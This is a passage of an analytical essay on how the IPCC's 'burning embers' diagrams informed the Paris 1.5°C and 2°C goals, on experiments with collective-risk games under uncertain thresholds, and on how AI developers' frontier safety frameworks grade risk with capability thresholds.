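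Those people did not claim that the figure could set the limit. At the first session Chris Field, who co-chaired the IPCC's work on impacts, told delegates that deciding what counts as dangerous requires value judgements that go beyond the methods of science. The delegates would have to decide which impacts to avoid, in what kind of future society, with what probability and for whom. A European Union representative nevertheless graded the risks himself, as manageable through adaptation at 1–2°C, significant at 2–3°C and potentially disastrous at 3–4°C. Another delegate asked what justified distinguishing "manageable" from "significant".

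The IPCC's 2014 embers reached the dialogue a year later. In their final report, the co-facilitators used a version of an IPCC figure that links the embers to cuts in emissions across three panels. A reader starts at 2°C on the embers in the left panel, follows a line across to the total carbon dioxide that people can emit before the world warms that much, and then finds the cut in yearly emissions that this total implies, which is 40–70% between 2010 and 2050.

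The co-facilitators wrote that at 2°C, risk would be high for unique and threatened systems, extreme weather and the distribution of impacts, and moderate for the other two categories. This simplified the 2014 diagram, which put the transition to high risk for the distribution of impacts at roughly 1.6–2.6°C. At 2°C that bar was orange, less than halfway to red, and only the bars for unique and threatened systems and extreme weather were red.

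The embers were less informative about how much worse 2°C would be than 1.5°C, the question that divided governments most. Few studies had compared the two. One expert thought this was partly because many scientists did not know that policymakers were discussing 1.5°C.

In December 2014, Katharine Mach of the IPCC presented a makeshift estimate of how much risk rises between 1.5°C and 2°C. The IPCC had rated 102 key risks for the present, for 2030–2040, and for the end of the century at 2°C and at 4°C. Warming in 2030–2040 would be somewhere around 1.5°C, so she used the ratings for those years to represent that temperature. She counted each step up the scale, such as from very low to low, as "one unit of risk", and found that going from 1.5°C to 2°C added about half a unit on average. That is about one level per degree, the rate Marbaix and colleagues later found in the Sixth Assessment's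 embers, but Mach's figure came from the bars for the key risks and not from the five main embers.

Mach listed the weaknesses herself. The two sets of ratings describe societies about fifty years apart, and other trends raise or lower risk over that time. The half unit understates the effect of the extra warming if people in 2090 are richer and better protected than in 2035, and overstates it if many more of them live on floodplains. The IPCC also had not made the ratings to compare the two limits. The co-facilitators put the half unit in the main text of their report and most of these caveats in an annex, with a footnote pointing there.

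One delegate also asked why the average rose by only half a unit when the IPCC itself had said that half the world's coral reefs might survive 1.5°C and almost none would survive 2°C. The expert replied that reefs would be marginalised, not wiped out, and that the change could be much greater for the affected regions than for the world. A delegate whose country was already suffering severe damage said that "moderate" was not a convincing label for the distribution of impacts. Another asked how that label could be right when the chapter on Africa rated many risks there as high. Experts answered that the embers were aggregates and did not describe any one region. That is a fair defence of the method, but it means that the people with most at stake could not find their own situation in the figure.

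### "Guardrail" or "defence line"

The co-facilitators condensed the dialogue into ten messages, three of which matter most here. In Message 4 they say that the "guardrail" concept, a limit that "guarantees full protection from dangerous anthropogenic interference", no longer works, because severe impacts were already occurring at 0.85°C. In Message 5 they call the idea that warming is safe up to 2°C "inadequate" and describe the limit as "a defence line that needs to be stringently defended", adding that less warming would be preferable. In Message 10 they say that the science on 1.5°C was "less robust", but that "efforts should be made to push the defence line as low as possible".

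In their conclusions, the co-facilitators suggested restating the goal as a "defence line" or "buffer zone", which would favour emission paths that stay well below 2°C. A government that treats 2°C as a guardrail can plan for 1.9°C of warming and consider the job done. If 2°C is a defence line, 1.9°C is still a bad result, though better than 2°C, and every tenth of a degree of warming avoided is worth something.

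The embers support the argument that 2°C is not safe well, since the bars for unique systems and extreme weather were already red at that level. They give much weaker support for 1.5°C as the specific limit. Those two bars turned red at about 1.6°C, but that figure was converted from a round number. The 2014 diagram placed the change at 1°C above the 1986–2005 average, which is about 1.6°C above pre-industrial levels.

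Message 10 is also more cautious than its headline. The co-facilitators wrote that it was unclear whether going from 1.5°C to 2°C would raise risk only gradually or also bring some abrupt changes, though evidence from past climates hinted at abrupt changes. They noted that a 1.5°C limit would cost more and rely more on removing carbon dioxide from the air, and they argued for the lower limit as a precaution. Campaigners left out most of these qualifications. In June 2015, Climate Action Network's *CAN Submission* (2015) urged governments to recognise the significance of 1.5°C and said the dialogue's message "could not be clearer".

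### Paris, and the evidence that followed

Governments disagreed over the report that same month in Bonn. *2013-2015 Review* (Chiew, 2015), a bulletin from the campaign group Third World Network, describes four rounds of consultations and a six-hour private session. Small island states, the least developed countries and the European Union wanted a decision that included the dialogue's findings. Saudi Arabia, with support from China and India, wanted a short procedural note. The Saudi delegate argued that the mandate to "report" did not include summarising or drawing conclusions, and asked for a break to consult lawyers on the word's meaning. Some developing countries complained that the findings were a selection from the IPCC's assessment. The talks ended without agreement and moved to Paris.

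A "Proposal by the President" of the conference settled the matter. UNFCCC's *The 2013−2015 review* (2015) dates it to 12 December, a day after the meeting was due to end. Governments adopted it without changing the goal. They took note of the dialogue and its ten messages, and decided to hold warming "to well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, "recognizing that this would significantly reduce the risks and impacts of climate change". Article 2 of the Paris Agreement has the same wording.

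In the same decision, governments encouraged scientists to fill gaps that the dialogue had identified, including the expected impacts of warming below 1.5°C. In the separate decision adopting the Paris Agreement (UNFCCC, 2015), they invited the IPCC to produce a special report in 2018 on the impacts of 1.5°C of warming and the emission paths that lead to it, so they commissioned much of the evidence for the goal after choosing it.

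The IPCC published that report, *Global Warming of 1.5°C*, in October 2018. Its embers showed a clear difference between the two limits:

| Reason for concern | At 1.5°C | At 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems | High, starting to turn very high | Very high |
| Extreme weather events | High | High |
| Distribution of impacts | Moderate, starting to turn high | High |
| Global aggregate impacts | Moderate, starting to turn high | Halfway to high |
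| Large-scale singular events | A third of the way to high | Two thirds of the way to high |

The studies behind the colours showed sharper contrasts between 1.5°C and 2°C. Coral reefs were projected to decline by a further 70–90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C. At 1.5°C, 6% of insect species would lose over half of the area with a suitable climate, compared with 18% at 2°C. The Arctic Ocean would be free of sea ice in about one summer per century at 1.5°C and at least one per decade at 2°C.

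These numbers strengthened the case for 1.5°C over 2°C, but they also made 1.5°C look worse than it had in the advice delegates heard before Paris. In 2014 an IPCC expert had told them that up to half of the reefs might remain intact at 1.5°C. Four years later, the projection was that 10–30% of the remaining reefs would survive.

The goal seems to have shaped the figure as well. On four of the five embers of 2018, the transition from moderate to high risk starts at 1.0°C or 1.5°C and ends at 1.5°C, 2.0°C or 2.5°C. Nature is unlikely to change at such regular intervals. Governments had asked about 1.5°C, so researchers ran their models at 1.5°C and 2°C, and the experts placed the colours at the temperatures that had been studied. If the embers show risks beginning to climb at 1.5°C, that is partly because negotiators had chosen that number.

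### What the record can prove

People who took part believe that the science mattered. Fischlin, who co-facilitated the dialogue, writes that its report served as a basis for the negotiations in Paris. Zommers and colleagues write that IPCC reports informed the "well below 2 °C" goal. The two accounts are not independent, since Fischlin is one of Zommers's co-authors, and neither singles out the embers from the rest of the reports.

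The documents show that negotiators had the embers before Paris, in a report whose ten messages the final decision mentions. The co-facilitators had suggested "keeping warming well below 2 °C", and had written that a 2°C limit "would significantly reduce the projected risks of climate change". Both phrases reappear almost word for word in the goal. They are ordinary enough that its drafters could have arrived at them independently, but the second fits slightly oddly there. The co-facilitators were comparing 2°C with higher levels of warming, while the Agreement applies the phrase to a goal that includes 1.5°C.

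The dispute in Bonn is better evidence that the report had influence, since delegations rarely spend days keeping a document's contents out of a decision if they think the contents make no difference. But Saudi Arabia may have feared that other governments could quote the report, rather than that it would change anyone's mind.

The texts cannot show what would have happened without the diagram. To show that, a historian would need evidence that a government changed its position because of it, such as a delegation that opposed 1.5°C in 2013, cited the embers in its internal advice and supported 1.5°C in 2015. Official summaries seldom contain such evidence because they leave out ministers' private conversations. The positions they do record are evidence against the diagram's influence, since small island states were already asking for work on 1.5°C at the dialogue's first session, before the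 2014 embers existed.

Governments named 1.5°C in 2010 and did not ask for a full assessment of it until they had adopted it. This order of events suggests that the diagram lent authority to a number governments had already proposed. But the review could have ended by reaffirming 2°C as safe, and the diagram made that position hard to defend. At most, the evidence suggests that the diagram helped to discredit 2°C as a safe limit, while the choice of 1.5°C owed more to bargaining and precaution.

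### Drawing a line on a gradient

A more basic objection is that no diagram of this kind could have justified either number. In *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* (2016), Reto Knutti and three other climate scientists argued that the public wrongly believes scientists identified 2°C as a safe limit. They wrote that no scientific assessment had defended it as one, and that science alone cannot determine what level is safe. The scientists who first produced the embers had warned in 2001 that their temperatures "are not intended to define absolute thresholds", as Zommers and colleagues recall.

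Since each reader has to decide how much risk is too much, different readers can take very different limits from the same bars:

| Rule that a government might adopt | Limit from the 2014 embers | Limit from the 2018 embers |
|---|---|---|
| No ember may turn fully red | About 1.6°C | About 1.5°C |
| The distribution of impacts may not turn fully red | 2.6°C | 2.0°C |
| Only global aggregate impacts count, and they may not turn fully red | About 3.6°C | 2.5°C |

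Within one column, the limit differs by a degree or more depending on the rule. Along each row, the limit falls as the science changes, although the government's values stay the same. The Paris goal is close to the limit from the first rule, but nothing in the diagram shows that this rule is better than the others. An expert at the dialogue made much the same point when he said that setting the limit "depends on the values and interests of Parties".

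Knutti and his colleagues still thought global temperature was the best quantity for governments to target. A fixed limit also lets people check progress, which a gradient of risk does not. Total carbon dioxide emissions and warming rise roughly in proportion, so any temperature limit can be converted into a fixed budget. For a better than 66% chance of staying under 2°C, the dialogue's experts put the budget at about 790 billion tonnes of carbon since industrialisation began. Countries can compare their plans with this budget, and campaigners can say when the world is about to exceed it.

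A temperature limit works much like a speed limit. The danger to a pedestrian rises steadily with a car's speed, without a sudden jump at the limit, but the limit is useful because everyone knows it. It becomes a problem when drivers assume that nobody gets hurt at that speed. One speaker at the dialogue, Jason Lowe of Britain's Hadley Centre, suggested setting several temperature limits, each with its own probability, such as an even chance of staying below 2°C and a 90% chance of staying below 4°C. This would suit a diagram of gradually rising risk better than a single limit does, but it would also be harder to communicate, which may be why governments settled for something simpler.

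So the objection holds against anyone who claims that the embers show 1.5°C to be the correct limit. It is weaker against the Paris wording, which avoids the word "safe" and names two temperatures, 2°C to stay well below and 1.5°C to try for. This wording is closer to a gradient than the Cancún text was.

### Crossing 1.5°C

In October 2026 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) called exceeding 1.5°C, measured as an average over several decades, "imminent and unavoidable". The statement appears in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a blog post that reprints UNEP's text. A year earlier, UNEP's *The world is likely to exceed a key global warming target soon* (2025) had used milder language, calling the crossing likely "within the next decade".

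UNEP now plans for an overshoot, in which warming passes 1.5°C and then falls as people remove more carbon dioxide from the air than they emit. In UNEP's lowest remaining scenario, warming has a 66% chance of peaking within 1.7–1.8°C and about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C or below by 2100. This would require cutting emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, while countries' pledges would cut them by 11–15%.

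UNEP's finding that the 1.5°C goal can no longer be met with little or no overshoot is less of a break with the goal's origins than it sounds. The co-facilitators had told governments in 2015 that all the available 1.5°C scenarios involved an overshoot, and in the Paris review decision governments asked for scenarios that were below 1.5°C "by 2100".

The news also shows how differently people treat a line and a gradient once warming passes 1.5°C. The UN's information centre for Western Europe headlined its page on the report, UNRIC's *Climate* (2026), with the claim that the 1.5°C goal "is no longer viable". UNEP maintains that the scenario still fits the Paris goal, and in September it called 1.5°C the "central benchmark for climate ambition", according to Argus Media's *World to exceed 1.5°C rise in 'next few years': UN* (2026). A reader who took the number for a guardrail will conclude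 that the effort has failed. The embers show no sudden change at 1.5°C. The latest bar for the distribution of impacts is plain yellow at 1.5°C, two fifths of the way to red at 1.7°C and fully red at 2°C, so a lower peak is worth as much after warming passes 1.5°C as before. UNEP makes the same argument when it writes that exceedance "does not mark a single uniform state of risk".

However, UNEP adds that each further year above 1.5°C raises the risk, and the embers cannot show this because each colour describes a lasting temperature. Suppose warming climbs from 1.5°C to 1.7°C and back in straight lines, over 20 years on one path and 60 on another. The colour at the peak is the same on both, but multiplying the average excess (0.1°C) by the number of years gives 2 degree-years above the limit for the short path and 6 for the long one.

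Whether that difference matters depends on the harm. Heatwaves and heavy rain respond to the current temperature, so for them the ember is a fair guide as temperatures rise and perhaps as they fall. Ice sheets and the deep ocean respond slowly and keep changing after the temperature stops rising. Three times the exposure could mean about three times the ice loss, or much more if the longer path pushes an ice sheet past the point where it can recover. The dialogue's experts had warned that sea-level rise depends on the path of emissions as well as the final temperature.

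A diagram for overshoot would need to show at least one more dimension, for example with a separate ember for each length of time above 1.5°C. Experts could draw one with their existing procedures, but they would have few studies to use and would probably have low confidence in the transitions between risk levels.

A promise to return to 1.5°C by 2100 after overshooting it can make the overshoot seem like a temporary problem, especially to anyone who assumes from the embers diagram that risks will fall back as temperatures drop. In *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), the research institute Climate Analytics criticizes UNEP's September report for hardly mentioning a fossil fuel phase-out.

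## Experiments on risk graphs and uncertain thresholds

The negotiating record shows that delegates had the embers in front of them, but not how they interpreted the colours. A controlled experiment could test how people read the diagram, but none seems to have been published. Some readers may take white to mean safe, or red to mean probable, and nobody appears to have measured how many do. Researchers have, however, tested other IPCC graphs on officials, students and the public. Economists and psychologists have also paid people to play games in which a group must act together to avoid a shared loss. These games are relevant to a different worry about the embers, that people may find it harder to cooperate against a danger when its threshold is uncertain.

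### How people read other IPCC graphs

Fischer et al. (2020) tested two graphs on 110 decision-makers from climate-related organisations in 54 countries and on 33 junior German diplomats. Both graphs came from the IPCC's 2014 volume on impacts, as Carbon Brief's *The perils of counter-intuitive design in IPCC graphics* explains. One followed the principles of intuitive design and the other broke them. Only a minority of the decision-makers misread the intuitive graph. Most participants misread the other one, confidently drawing the opposite conclusion to the one its designers intended.

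The embers mostly follow intuition, since higher on the chart means hotter and darker means worse. White is the exception, because it looks safe but does not mean safe. If Fischer's result carries over, readers are most likely to make confident mistakes about the white areas.

A second study, by McMahon, Stauffacher and Knutti (2015), examined how non-technical readers interpret the IPCC's graph of future warming under different scenarios. The graph shows a spread of outcomes because scientists do not know exactly how the climate will respond to a given amount of emissions, and nobody knows how much people will choose to emit. The researchers warned that readers who confuse these two sources of uncertainty could overestimate the scientific uncertainty and underestimate how much depends on human choices. Readers of the embers could make a similar mistake, since the blended colours represent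 both gradually rising risk and expert uncertainty.

The written definitions of the colours help only people who read them. In a study of three draft IPCC graphics, more than half of the participants said they tended to look at the graphics before the main text, according to USC Today's *Graphics about climate change*. Many other people see only the picture. Battocletti et al. (2023) list news organisations that reprinted figures from the Sixth Assessment's summaries, including Reuters, CNN and Le Monde.

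Design can also change how worried people are. PreventionWeb's *Effective visual communication of climate change* describes a test of redesigned IPCC graphs in which one new version left participants more concerned than the original. Deliberate colour-coding helped participants understand the graphs and made them seem more credible, while even small changes to standard chart types caused confusion. These results give some support to critics who think the embers' colours add force of their own. They do not show that the extra concern was excessive, since the original graph may have left people less worried than the evidence warranted.

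Only one of these experiments took place among negotiators at work. For *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 people from more than 100 countries at the 2015 Paris conference. More than half were negotiators, including eight who led their delegations. Each person estimated how likely various amounts of warming were by 2100, saw climate model forecasts in one of several formats, and then estimated again. People tended to stick to their first estimates, but they moved further towards the forecasts when they saw each model's estimate as well as the overall range.

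The researchers repeated the experiment with European business students, who had similar initial expectations. The students moved closer to the forecasts than the policymakers had, and the format made no difference. Bosetti and colleagues conclude that designers should test a graphic on the people who will use it. Their result also suggests a cheap experiment with the embers. The IPCC publishes only the range a team of experts agreed on, and negotiators might find it more persuasive if it appeared beside each expert's private estimate.

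### Paying to avoid a shared loss

A group may understand a risk and still not act on it, because each member would rather the others paid. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a game that Manfred Milinski and colleagues created in 2008 to model this problem. Six players each receive €40, and in each of ten rounds every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, the money pays for a newspaper advertisement about the climate and the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, they risk losing everything they have kept.

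Suppose that in the first round four players give €2 each, one gives €4 and one gives nothing. The fund then holds €12, on course for €120. That leaves the four with €38 each, the generous player with €36 and the free-rider with €40. If everyone continues this way, the group succeeds, but the free-rider ends with €40 and the generous player with nothing. If two of the others notice the free-riding and stop paying, the fund falls short and everyone is at risk.

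Milinski's team set the probability of the loss at 90%, 50% or 10%. A player who pays a fair share of €20 keeps €20 if the target is met. In a group where nobody pays, each player keeps an average of €4 at 90%, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Paying is therefore clearly worthwhile only at 90%. Most groups missed the target, and even at 90% only about half reached it.

Groups do better when the loss is certain and they can tell one another their plans. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2011) changed both features at once in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*. If a group missed the target, its players always lost 90% of their remaining money, and twice during the game players could propose a total for the group. All ten groups that knew the target was €120 reached it.

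### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Dannenberg's team also ran versions in which the target could lie anywhere from €0 to €240 and was set by a draw after the last round. The participants were 300 students in Magdeburg, 60 in each version. Groups generally paid less when they did not know the target. They paid least, and most erratically, when they also did not know how likely each possible target was. Groups coped better if members signalled early that they would contribute and shared the cost evenly.

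Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, ran a one-shot game with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips for the group at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every member lost €15.

With the threshold fixed at 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. The other two failed because one member of each broke a pledge. When the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. But when the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, nine groups bought fewer than 100 and were certain to lose. The tenth reduced its probability of a loss only to 93%, and also lost.

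An uncertain threshold gives each player a reason to cheat. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 and the group has bought 150 chips, one more chip lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each player, and the chip also pays each player €0.05. The ten players together gain €2 from a chip that costs €1, so the group should buy it, but the buyer gets back only €0.20. If the threshold is known to be 150, a player whose 15 chips complete the total pays €6 for them and avoids a loss of €15, so that player is better off buying them than cheating.

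An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return, so buying it is worthwhile only if it reduces the buyer's expected loss by at least that much. The reduction is €15 divided by the width of the range, so the range can be at most about 15.8 chips wide. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction on 500 students:

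| Threshold | Cut in a player's expected loss per extra chip | Predicted result | Result for ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Not applicable | Success | Eight avoided the loss |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | Success | Four avoided it for certain, and the rest had at least a 30% chance |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | Failure | None avoided it |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | Failure | None avoided it |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | Failure | One had a 7% chance, and the rest had none |

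Cooperation held when the range was 10 chips and broke down when it was 20. The limit of 15.8 chips depends on the stakes. If the loss were €150 instead of €15, the same formula would allow a range of about 158 chips, and even the 100–200 game should succeed. Countries could therefore cooperate to avoid a real tipping point despite uncertainty about where it lies, if the harm were large enough compared with the cost of avoiding it. Researchers would have to estimate both to find out whether it is, and estimates of economic damage differ too widely to settle the matter.

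### Gradual harm against a cliff edge

Barrett and Dannenberg also came close to testing a gradient against a line. *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (2014) compared the games with known and uncertain thresholds to a third game that had none. There, each chip that players failed to buy cost everyone €0.05, so harm rose smoothly.

| Game | Best total for the group | Average total | Players who kept their pledges |
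|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual harm, no threshold | 100 chips | 49 chips | 33% |
| Threshold between 100 and 200 | 200 chips | 77 chips | 18% |
| Threshold at 150 | 150 chips | 151 chips | 98% |

Players contributed more money when the danger had an uncertain threshold than when it rose gradually. This supports negotiators who chose to speak of "dangerous" climate change, although the 77 chips contributed were too few to prevent the disaster. But players in the threshold games also stood to lose an extra €15, so they had a reason to pay more however the risk was described. The experiment shows that people respond to thresholds, but not that drawing a threshold on a graph of gradual risk would make them pay more.

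The 2012 and 2014 papers report matching results for the fixed threshold and for the 100–200 range, down to the number of groups that succeeded, which suggests that Barrett and Dannenberg reused the same groups. If so, 800 students took part in the three experiments, not 1,200.

### Replications and contrary results

Other researchers have found the same effect, but weaker. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) ran the ten-round game with 240 people at an Australian university. In a newer experiment, *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, they recruited 750 people online and compared a cheap target with an expensive one. The table shows the share of groups whose payments reached the fixed target or, where the target was uncertain, the middle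 of its range.

| Experiment | Known threshold | Uncertain threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012, one round | 80% | 0% |
| Hurlstone and colleagues, 2025, ten rounds | 90% | 30% |
| Hurlstone and colleagues, newer, target half of players' money | 100% | 80% |
| Hurlstone and colleagues, newer, target three quarters of players' money | 64% | 28% |

The last two rows show more mixed results. When the target was cheap, uncertainty did not significantly reduce what groups paid. When it was expensive, more than a third of the groups failed to reach it, although they knew exactly where the threshold was. Even an exactly known threshold may not be enough to make groups succeed if the target is very expensive to reach, as staying below 1.5°C would have been.

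Hurlstone's team also tested warnings that arrived halfway through the game. In the 2025 experiment, a warning that narrowed the range from $0–240 to $108–132 raised the average chance of escaping the loss from 42% to 61%, though with only ten groups in each version the difference could be due to luck. A vaguer warning, of $84–156, did not help. Even with the precise warning, groups mostly aimed for the middle, $120, which left an even chance of disaster. Another $2 from each player would have removed the danger, but only two of the ten groups paid it. If governments treat a range the same way, they may aim for an ember's median, although the transition to higher risk starts at a lower temperature.

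Dannenberg and colleagues review some earlier experiments that found uncertainty could help. In one, uncertainty raised contributions when the average threshold was high and lowered them when it was low, nearly the opposite of Hurlstone's pattern. In another, moderate uncertainty helped. Evidence on unknown odds is also mixed. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* cites some studies in which groups did better when they knew the probabilities and others that found no significant difference.

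*Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty* (Rocha, Schill and colleagues, 2020) reports the clearest contrary result, from a fishing game played with 256 fishers in four communities on Colombia's Caribbean coast. Groups of four shared a stock of 50 fish and could talk to each other. In some versions, a climate event would or might slow the stock's recovery once it fell below 28. The fishers took less when they faced this threat, and least when the event had a 50% chance of happening each round. Cooperation did not break down even when they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 90%.

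Rocha and colleagues conclude that communicating uncertainty matters more than locating tipping points precisely. Their game doesn't quite support that, because the fishers always knew that the critical level was 28 fish and were unsure only whether the event would happen. Barrett and Dannenberg's players knew that a threshold existed but not where it was. The two results are compatible and together suggest that people who know what they must do to avoid a danger can cooperate even when it may not come.

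### Whether to draw a line

The shading in the embers accurately shows that experts cannot name the temperature at which harm becomes severe, but the games suggest that this kind of uncertainty makes free-riding more tempting. A line at 1.5°C, by contrast, gives everyone the same target.

But drawing a line on a chart does not make an uncertain threshold certain. Players in the successful games cooperated because they believed the rules, and they lost real money if they missed the target by a single chip. A government that knows 1.5°C is a negotiated number has no reason to think that 1.51°C brings a sudden penalty, so the chart does not change its incentives. If the IPCC drew a sharp edge without evidence, it would also risk its credibility, which Barrett and Dannenberg regard as the reason negotiators wanted science to supply the threshold.

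An experiment could separate the effect of the graph from the effect of the risk itself. Every group would play the same game with the same odds, but half would see a blended bar and the other half would see the same bar with a line at an agreed target. If the groups shown the line contributed more, the line would be helping people coordinate without changing the risk. None of the experiments described here does this, so the claim that a sharp message works better than a graded one remains a plausible guess.

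Governments could instead create the penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries that stay outside it. If a country loses more from the restrictions than it gains from free-riding, it will join even if no one knows where the natural threshold is. With that kind of enforcement, a limit only needs to be clear and agreed, and the diagram can still show risk rising gradually.

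### From students to governments

Barrett and Dannenberg argue that their results fit the climate talks, where countries agreed on a goal and then pledged too little to meet it. The resemblance is weak evidence, since lobbying, elections and disputes over who should pay could produce the same gap. The experiment's instructions did not mention the climate, which kept students' opinions about it out of the game but also left out much of what drives real ministers.

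Most of the games also give every player the same money and the same loss, whereas rich countries can pay more and poor ones often suffer sooner. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment in which the software made three players give as much as possible for three rounds while three others gave nothing. When all six could then choose, the players who had given nothing still gave much less. Groups succeeded far more often if players could announce what they intended to give, because the richer ones could promise to make up the difference. Real negotiators talk constantly, so games without communication probably understate what they can achieve.

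Repetition also seems to help. Uncertainty did less damage in the ten-round games than in the one-shot game, and governments meet every year. But real uncertainty is messier than a spinning wheel with equal odds. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026), which counts AI among the technologies that can create such dilemmas, adds that misinformation can make people unsure of a threshold.

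The direction of the main effect is therefore more likely to hold for governments than its size. A wide range of possible thresholds gives any self-interested player, whether a student or a finance ministry, a reason to hold back. The point at which cooperation collapses depends on stakes that the experimenters chose, and Hurlstone's team warn against matching their tokens to the Paris limits. Evidence from reading tests is weaker still, because each test used particular graphs and none used the embers. The Paris interviews are a reason for particular caution about tests on students, because designers relying on such tests would have concluded that the format of a forecast did not matter, although it did matter to the policymakers.

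## How AI risk is graded today

AI developers mostly grade risk with thresholds, whereas the IPCC uses gradients. A company defines a capability threshold, which is an ability that would make a model dangerous, then tests new models for it and plans stronger protections for any model that has it. The published policy containing these thresholds is called a frontier safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such policies. They include Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, as well as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which have the most developed frameworks.

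### "If the model can do X, then do Y"

These frameworks grew out of the if-then commitment. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes it as a commitment that if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if necessary to ensure this. For example, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, consumers must not be able to easily get it to do so. Karnofsky called capability X a tripwire.

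Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published thresholds by then, but hadn't explained how they chose them. Karnofsky proposed that a tripwire should correspond to a plausible way of causing harm, require protections that are hard to put in place, describe an ability that might emerge fairly soon, and be specific enough to guide a test. He also looked for a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.

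He counted only the damage that would remain after society had responded, much as IPCC experts must assume some level of adaptation before they assign a colour. This excluded some worrying abilities. A model that was good at fraud might cause early losses, but banks would then spend more on detecting it.

Two of his six tripwires concern chemical and biological weapons: advising a nonexpert on making one, and helping a moderately resourced state deploy far more damaging ones. Two concern cyberattacks: greatly strengthening such a state's operations, and greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws. The other two are making professional persuasion much more cost-effective, and automating AI research or dramatically accelerating it.

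Karnofsky paired each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as producing a biological weapon. Passing the test would not prove that the model was dangerous in the real world. But there would be no harder test to run, so he argued that the developer should assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

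Developers use a threshold to decide when to act, while the IPCC uses an ember to show how harm grows. Whoever writes the threshold therefore decides how much risk justifies costly protection, a value judgement that the IPCC leaves to governments. Karnofsky acknowledged this and wanted input from the public as well as specialists.

### The frameworks in force in late 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which took effect in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2. OpenAI published a separate document on its legal duties in May 2026, but it still described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026.

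| Developer | Thresholds or levels | What reaching one triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four thresholds: known types of chemical and biological weapon, novel types, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Protections that the company plans for itself, beside a stricter standard that it recommends for the whole industry |
| OpenAI | High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical |
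| Google DeepMind | Tracked Capability Levels, then Critical Capability Levels | Proportionate assessment and protection at the tracked level, the strictest governance at the critical one |

AI companies name their risk levels differently, so their "critical" models are not directly comparable. OpenAI rates a model as High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, which Karnofsky quotes, placed a very similar ability among its Critical levels. Anthropic has a threshold for this ability but no grade.

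Google DeepMind has moved towards finer grading by adding tracked levels, which apply when a risk becomes significant but is not yet critical, according to the newsletter summary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses that model's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities against both the tracked and critical levels. The tracked level roughly corresponds to yellow on an ember.

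Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matched fixed lists of controls, called AI Safety Levels, to rising levels of capability, and Anthropic committed not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the fixed lists for future models because it considered them too rigid. It now asks developers to make a strong argument that the risk is low, and lets them choose how to make it.

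Its other reason is the free-rider problem, which also appeared in the threshold games. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. So the company separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks everyone should do, and says it "cannot commit" to following the second list on its own. It does promise to delay development or release if necessary when it clearly leads the field with a highly capable model, or when every competitor with such a model can show strong safety measures.

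This weakens the "then" in the if-then commitment. One of the people who developed the idea with METR in 2023 recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that an original goal was to force developers to work urgently on protections. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company won't keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. It also notes that the new risk reports still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

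### A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how awkward it is to draw a sharp line for an ability that grows gradually. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

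Doubling the pace means making two years of baseline progress in one year. If computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a baseline year, the combined gain is ninefold. Because yearly gains multiply, a year at double the pace would bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times, not 18.

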